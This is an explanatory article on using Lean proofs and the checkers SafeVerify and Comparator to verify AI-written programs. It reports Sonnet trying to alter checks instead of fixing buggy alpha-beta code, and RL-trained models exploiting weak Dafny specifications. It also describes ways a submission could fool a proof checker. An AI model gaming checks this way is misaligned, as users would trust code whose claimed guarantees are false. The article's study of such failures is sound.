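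The run also gives no false-alarm rate, because GasStationManager tested only programs they already knew were wrong. Suppose 300 of GPT-4o's other programs were correct and the script wrongly flagged 5% of them. Then 15 of the 52 flags a user saw would be false. The real rate may be lower because these problems had passed the dataset's filter, although the diagonal-moves problem had also passed it.

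### Proofs inside the program

A counterexample for a whole program does not show which line is wrong. To address this, GasStationManager drew on their work on dependent types, which they had used in December 2024 to prove memoized functions correct.

Duve explains the technique with a coin puzzle. The owner of a coin marked n can sell it for n dollars or exchange it for coins marked n/2, n/3 and n/4, rounded down. A coin marked 12 is worth 13 dollars, because the owner can exchange it for coins marked 6, 4 and 3 and sell those. A simple recursive function f defines the best total for each coin. The memoized program computes the same totals but saves each one in a table.

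Duve first tried to prove the finished program equal to f and got stuck, because the proof depends on every entry in the table being right at every step. GasStationManager's technique requires each entry that gives the value v for coin n to also contain a proof that f(n) = v. To store 13 for coin 12, the program has to prove that f(12) = 13, which follows from the definition of f and the proofs stored with the entries for 6, 4 and 3. If a bug made the program store 12 instead, it would need a proof that f(12) = 12, which does not exist.

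Sonnet applied this technique to a new function after seeing one worked example. In a second trial, which GasStationManager described in the GasStationManager chat thread, Sonnet worked on the problem of cutting a rod into pieces for the highest total price, and could run Lean itself. It often wrote `sorry` in place of proofs, to fill in later. LeanTool could not yet extract the goals at these gaps, so GasStationManager added that feature the same month.

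The gaps also turned out to be useful for finding bugs. Each marks a claim about one place in the program, and a script can test the claim before anyone proves it. If the test fails, the error is probably nearby. GasStationManager compares this to credit assignment in machine learning, where a system has to work out which of its many steps caused a bad result.

### Alpha-beta search

In March 2025 GasStationManager chose a harder example, alpha-beta search, an algorithm for games such as chess. The simpler minimax algorithm gives each position a value for the player whose turn it is. It examines every move, takes the value of the resulting position for the opponent, reverses the sign, and keeps the highest result. Alpha-beta search skips moves that cannot affect the outcome. It receives two limits, alpha and beta, and has to find the exact value only if that value lies between them.

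GasStationManager wrote these conditions into the return type. With the names changed, it looks like this:

```lean
inductive Answer (g : GameTree) (alpha beta : Int) where
  | atLeast (h : minimax g ≥ beta)
  | atMost (h : minimax g ≤ alpha)
  | exactly (v : Int) (h : minimax g = v)
```

The program can report that a game tree's value is at least beta, at most alpha, or exactly v, and each report needs a proof. The model first writes `sorry` for the proofs it does not have. LeanTool extracts the goal at each gap, and the model adds a line that evaluates the goal and prints a warning if it is false. For a gap in an `atMost` report, the program runs minimax and checks that the value is no more than alpha. A script then runs the program on random game trees.

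GasStationManager would have preferred to put Plausible directly into the gaps, but it often failed there, including inside recursive functions. They also had to write the generator of random game trees by hand. Reservoir's *Specimen*, a later library that complements Plausible, can derive some kinds of generators automatically.

GasStationManager gave the task to Claude Sonnet 3.7 in May 2025. Sonnet wrote the whole program at once, with 12 checks, 2 of which did not match the goals that LeanTool extracted. After Sonnet corrected those checks, the script tested about 10 random trees before reaching the coding assistant's two-minute time limit, and the program passed on all of them. GasStationManager then tried to fill in the proofs by hand, got stuck, and realised that the program was wrong. A longer run of 200 trees found one failure.

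In the tree that failed, the first player has three moves. The first two are worth 1 each, and the third wins the game, which is worth 100. The program found that the second move was no better than the first, skipped the third, and gave the position a value of 1. Sonnet had confused upper and lower bounds. A lower bound on the opponent's value is an upper bound on the player's own, so it ruled out only the second move, and the program should have gone on to check the third.

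If the true failure rate was 0.5%, testing 10 random trees had only about a 5% chance of revealing the error, and testing 200 had about a 63% chance. A 95% chance would take about 600 trees. One failure isn't enough to estimate the rate reliably, but the calculation shows why passing the first ten tests was weak evidence that the program was correct, especially since it had 12 branches.

Sonnet could not repair the program. It first tried to change the checks instead of the code. Sonnet accepted GasStationManager's explanation that the checks were right, but some of its suggestions called minimax inside the alpha-beta function, which defeats the purpose of the algorithm. Such a program could still satisfy the specification, because the return type requires a correct value but does not limit the computation used to find it. GasStationManager called the trial only a partial success, because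 ordinary random testing could also have detected the error and the extra checks had not led to a repair. They noted that Sonnet might have done better if it had built the program step by step.

GasStationManager (2025) tried that approach with Gemini 2.5 Pro later the same month. Gemini started with placeholder code and ran the tests as it filled in each branch. At one point it reversed the sign of a value when it went on to the next move in the same position, although the sign should change only when the turn passes to the opponent. It later caught and corrected the mistake. The finished program passed at least two test runs of 70 trees and another of 200.

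Gemini could not complete the proofs, so GasStationManager worked through them by hand and judged the program "essentially correct". In a few places, though, the program reported that a value was exactly alpha when it had established only that the value was at most alpha. This does not affect the final result for the whole game, but it can make a statement that still needs proof false, and so unprovable. Tests on more than 300 random trees had not exposed this error.

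In July 2025 GasStationManager repeated the task with Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The tests covered only 25 to 30 trees before the time limit. When Opus failed to prove one of the goals, it went back to an informal argument for why the goal should be true. As long as the argument seemed sound, it made sense to keep trying to write it in Lean. When the argument broke down, Opus examined the program and found a bug. Before this, GasStationManager had thought that only a much stronger Lean prover could learn anything from a failed proof.

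They also added a command to LeanTool, `check_false`, that tries to prove the opposite of a goal. If it succeeds, the goal is false, and either the program or the plan for the proof needs to change. Unlike random testing, `check_false` may be able to show that a goal is false without hitting a bad input.

Newer models have also tested much larger programs before proving them correct. According to a June 2026 talk published by Lean, a general-purpose AI converted the compression library zlib to Lean, made it pass the library's test suite, and then proved the code correct.

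## Checking the finished proof and judging what it guarantees

When a model delivers a program with a proof, someone has to check that the proof is complete and proves what the user asked for. GasStationManager built this check into Provably-Correct Vibe Coding, the demo app from July 2025. "Vibe coding" means describing a program in ordinary language and letting a model write it.

Suppose a user wants the function `larger`. The user enters its specification and leaves both the program and the proof blank:

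```lean
def larger (a b : Int) : Int := sorry
theorem larger_correct (a b : Int) :
    larger a b ≥ a ∧ larger a b ≥ b ∧
    (larger a b = a ∨ larger a b = b) := sorry
```

The user also chooses a model, such as Claude Sonnet, o3 or Gemini, and provides an API key to pay for it. The model writes the program and the proof, using LeanTool to find and fix its mistakes, and submits a file with both blanks filled in. SafeVerify, another of GasStationManager's programs, then accepts or rejects the file. GasStationManager tells users that if the file passes, they have code that is "guaranteed to satisfy the specification".

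### Comparing two files

A file that compiles may not prove the user's theorem, because Lean checks whatever theorem the file contains, and the model wrote the file. For example, a model could drop the last condition, return |a| + |b|, and submit a file that compiles without a warning but proves a weaker theorem.

*SafeVerify* therefore compares the compiled submission with the compiled specification. Every function and theorem in the specification must appear in the submission with the same name and type. A theorem's type is its statement, so a model that drops a condition changes the type and fails the check. Definitions the user has already finished must stay unchanged. SafeVerify also rechecks the whole submission with Lean's kernel and allows only Lean's three standard axioms (statements that Lean accepts without proof). Lean treats `sorry` as an extra axiom, so a proof with a gap fails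 too. These checks guard against submissions that manipulate Lean's environment, add axioms or exploit faulty tactics.

The user still has to write the specification with some care. If it contains a finished function that calls the unfinished one, SafeVerify lets the model change both, because both depend on `sorry`. The documentation also recommends compiling submissions in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they cannot damage other files, and scanning the source for a few keywords that SafeVerify does not check. The Arena already runs such a scan.

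### Other users, and an official checker

People outside GasStationManager's own projects also use SafeVerify, mostly in mathematics. The maintainers of PutnamBench, a benchmark of problems from an undergraduate mathematics competition, used it to verify some of the solutions on their leaderboard. Reservoir lists a copy of SafeVerify under the AI company Mistral AI, but the listing does not show what the company does with it. Adamczewski (2026) used it in *OEIS Open* to check AI proofs and disproofs of 492 open conjectures about integer sequences, as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus team had done before.

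The Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, has since built its own checker, Comparator. Rute (2025), in *FRO's new verifier*, asked how it would compare with SafeVerify, and Comparator's developer, Henrik Böving, said that it was "in a similar vein". Böving assumed that the user can trust the specification completely but that the submission may be "arbitrarily evil". *Comparator* runs the sandbox itself and can check the proof with a second kernel as well as Lean's own, so a false theorem would have to get past both.

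Rute wanted a tool to extract a short specification from a long AI-written proof, so people would only have to read the short file. Böving thought this could easily become a trap, because Comparator relies on the specification being trustworthy and the extracted one would come from the AI. GasStationManager wants humans to own the specification for much the same reason.

One Comparator check took 20 seconds on a single processor core, because Comparator also rechecks Mathlib. Böving considered this acceptable for a final verdict but too slow for reinforcement learning. Rute worried that if developers trained models without a fast and reliable checker, the models would learn to exploit weaknesses in Lean and nobody would notice. This matters for GasStationManager's plans, because they expect reinforcement learning to produce better coding AIs.

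Developers were slow to adopt either SafeVerify or Comparator. In January 2026, a member of the team behind the AI prover Seed-Prover said in *Does anyone use Comparator?*, replying to Rute (2025), that they had used neither. Comparator now seems to be taking over. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) accepts only proofs that pass it, and Adamczewski plans to switch to it. When Adamczewski rechecked one model's 147 accepted solutions, Comparator rejected those for five conjectures, whose Lean statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that had exceeded SafeVerify's resource limits, which brought the total to 144. The tools agreed on nearly all the proofs, so the switch gives little reason to doubt SafeVerify.

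### Can models now do the proving?

A checker is of little use if models cannot produce anything that passes it. In January 2025 GasStationManager assumed that models were much worse at proving than at programming, and later that year this was still true in Lean. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) collected 12,504 formal specifications, 7,141 of them in Lean, for *A Benchmark for Vericoding*. They use "vericoding" to mean having AI generate formally verified code from a formal specification. The success rates Tegmark gave in his talk, from 27% in Lean to 82% in Dafny, come from this benchmark. The tasks differed between languages, so the gaps do not measure the languages alone. But Dafny and Verus also use automatic solvers for much of the routine reasoning, while a Lean proof usually needs more explicit steps.

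In May 2026, Yao, a master's student at MIT, returned to this benchmark in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), using 423 of its Lean specifications. Yao first followed the original method, in which the model had five attempts and saw Lean's error messages after each one, but could not reason at length before answering or look anything up. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of the tasks, only slightly more than the 22.5% that GPT-5 had solved in 2025. Yao then let GPT-5.4 reason before answering, see its earlier attempts and search Mathlib.

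| GPT-5.4 | All 423 tasks | 62 tasks on very large numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Original method, 5 attempts | 24.6% | 9.7% |
| New method, 10 calls to the model | 60.3% | 19.4% |
| New method, 50 calls to the model | 95.0% | 87.1% |

The model was the same in all three rows, so the low scores of 2025 partly reflected how researchers used the models. This supports GasStationManager's approach of building tools around existing models. It is weaker evidence for the value of Lean's feedback in particular, because the model also received error messages under the original method.

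In another MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded open-source models for writing Dafny programs that passed the verifier. The success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but Tan found that the models were exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the intended problems. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their work over several turns, training raised the rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

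Mathematics has moved faster. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge had released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) reported that Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Nobody could read that many lines closely, but to trust the result, people need to understand only the statement and the definitions it uses. GasStationManager wants the same arrangement for software.

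One system's results show the difference between the two fields. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, used Anthropic's model Fable 5 to prove 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench and to prove or refute all 189 VERINA tasks. They then built a harder test from ordinary programming problems. An AI wrote solutions in Rust, a tool translated them into Lean, and an AI wrote statements about the translated programs. With 30 minutes for each statement, the system proved 1,054 out of 2,000, or 52.7%. Some of the others may have been false, so the system's true failure rate may be lower than 47.3%.

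The translated programs are harder to prove correct because they contain details that a mathematician would leave out. The sum of two integers always exists in mathematics, but a 32-bit integer has a largest value, so the proof also has to show that the sum fits. Loops and changes to stored data require similar extra proofs.

Project size is another problem. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write 43 whole software projects in Lean and prove them correct. The best agent finished 27, and there were 10 that no agent finished. Agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of building a library of shared lemmas, and rewriting one part of a project sometimes broke proofs elsewhere. Tan also reports weak preliminary results on tasks from a Rust cryptography library whose users include the messaging app Signal. Tan points out that there is far less verified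 code than formal mathematics to learn from, and that someone has to work out the specifications along with the program.

The gap that worried GasStationManager has therefore nearly closed for small functions, at least with a strong model and enough attempts, but it can still be very wide elsewhere. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports GPT-5.5's scores on a benchmark of 946 Rust problems published in May 2026. The model succeeded in writing the program 92.18% of the time, but when given a program and its specification, it succeeded in writing the proof only 13.95% of the time. Yao's experience suggests that a better method could raise the second figure considerably.

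### What a pass leaves uncovered

Even a perfect proof guarantees only what its theorem states, and that guarantee depends on the software that checks the proof and runs the program. Lean's kernel can have bugs. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) lists four, found with the help of AI and since fixed, that could have undermined Lean's proofs.

For example, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a Lean version of zlib, and proved it correct. One of its main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original data. Two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, but lean-zip has further proofs about the compression method itself.

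*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt in April 2026 to break the verified program. A programmer told a Claude agent to look for bugs, after removing the theorems and documentation so that signs of verification would not lead the agent to give up. Over about 19 hours, the agent's tools ran the program more than 105 million times on generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code.

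They did find two bugs outside the verified code. One was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which had no theorems. It used the size stated in a file's header without checking it, so a tiny file with an enormous stated size could make the program run out of memory and crash. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. The runtime could reserve too little memory for a very large request and then write past the end of that memory. This bug affected every version of Lean 4 at the time, and no proof about lean-zip could have ruled it out, because those proofs assume that the runtime works.

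Both bugs appeared when the program read a file. GasStationManager had suggested that people could check the input and output code by hand if there was little enough of it, but here that code contained one bug and the runtime beneath it contained the other. The proofs are still useful, because a reviewer can use the clean result for the verified code to decide where to look next. The programmer considered that result more remarkable than the bugs.

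A correct program can also be too slow to use. The smallest-factor problem in CodeProofBenchmark allows a program that tries 2, 3, 4 and so on until one of them divides the input. For a 100-digit number with no small factors, this could take longer than the age of the universe, but the program would still satisfy both theorems. SafeVerify can reject functions that Lean has not shown to finish, but it doesn't limit how long they take. Ye and colleagues saw agents swap hard-to-verify algorithms for simpler ones that met the same specification, which makes proofs easier but may make the programs slower. A user who cares about speed has to specify it separately or measure it.

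### Code and the physical world

GasStationManager presented this work at a seminar on guaranteed safe AI, an approach whose supporters have much larger ambitions. Ben Goldhaber and Steve Omohundro described the approach in their August 2024 post *Provably Safe AI*. It requires a world model to predict what an AI's actions will do, a safety specification to define which results are acceptable, and a verifier to check the actions against both.

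For `larger`, the world model is almost trivial because the function only turns two integers into a third, and Lean's rules completely determine the result. The theorem is the specification, and the kernel and SafeVerify verify the proof. By contrast, proving that a machine that makes DNA will never produce anything harmful would require a model of what each sequence could do inside a living body.

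Goldhaber and Omohundro want to go in that direction. Their list of projects includes formal models of engineering and a provably unpickable mechanical lock, and they hope provably safe infrastructure will make it harder for AI systems to take over. GasStationManager's proposal concerns programs, and its success does not depend on these wider plans.

Andrew Dickson criticized the wider plans that same month in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* on LessWrong. Dickson argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world, and that the most important dangers are too complex to model. Even with a model, nobody could collect enough data to run it. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Dickson also expected AI to help little with modelling until it was superintelligent,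 which would be too late. And anyone given a proof about a machine would still have to check that the actual machine matches it.

Omohundro replied that he agreed with most of the specific points but drew different conclusions. He argued that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones to be provably safe. He also thought that physics and engineering already supply suitable formal models, and that AI would soon make proofs easy to produce. He was right about the proofs. In 2024 *Provably Safe AI* reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD in about two years, and AI has since gone well past that level. But Dickson had accepted that AI would probably help with proving. His doubts were about models, data and specifications, and AI's skill at proving theorems does not resolve them.

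Most of these doubts do not apply to a pure function, which needs no model of cells or weather. Dickson himself considered code verification worthwhile, and gave the example of the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that certain bugs in the code would not make the software fail, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. The same limit applies to any verified program that controls a machine. Engineers can prove that a drone's software follows its rules by analysing only the software, but to prove that the drone will never hurt anyone, they also need a model of the drone, the wind and the people below.

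Dickson's point about matching a proof to the real system applies even to pure code. A user who has the source can check the proof and compile the program, but must still trust the compiler and runtime. Someone who sends data to a company's server, however, cannot tell whether the server runs the verified program. GasStationManager's demo avoids this problem by giving the code to the user, but many people use software as an online service.

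Another critic, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, broadly supports using AI to write verified software, but argued in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that it is no substitute for other work on AI safety. This objection does apply to the threat GasStationManager describes, an AI that persuades people to run harmful code. Demanding proofs would make that attack harder, but the same AI could still give people dangerous advice that involves no code.
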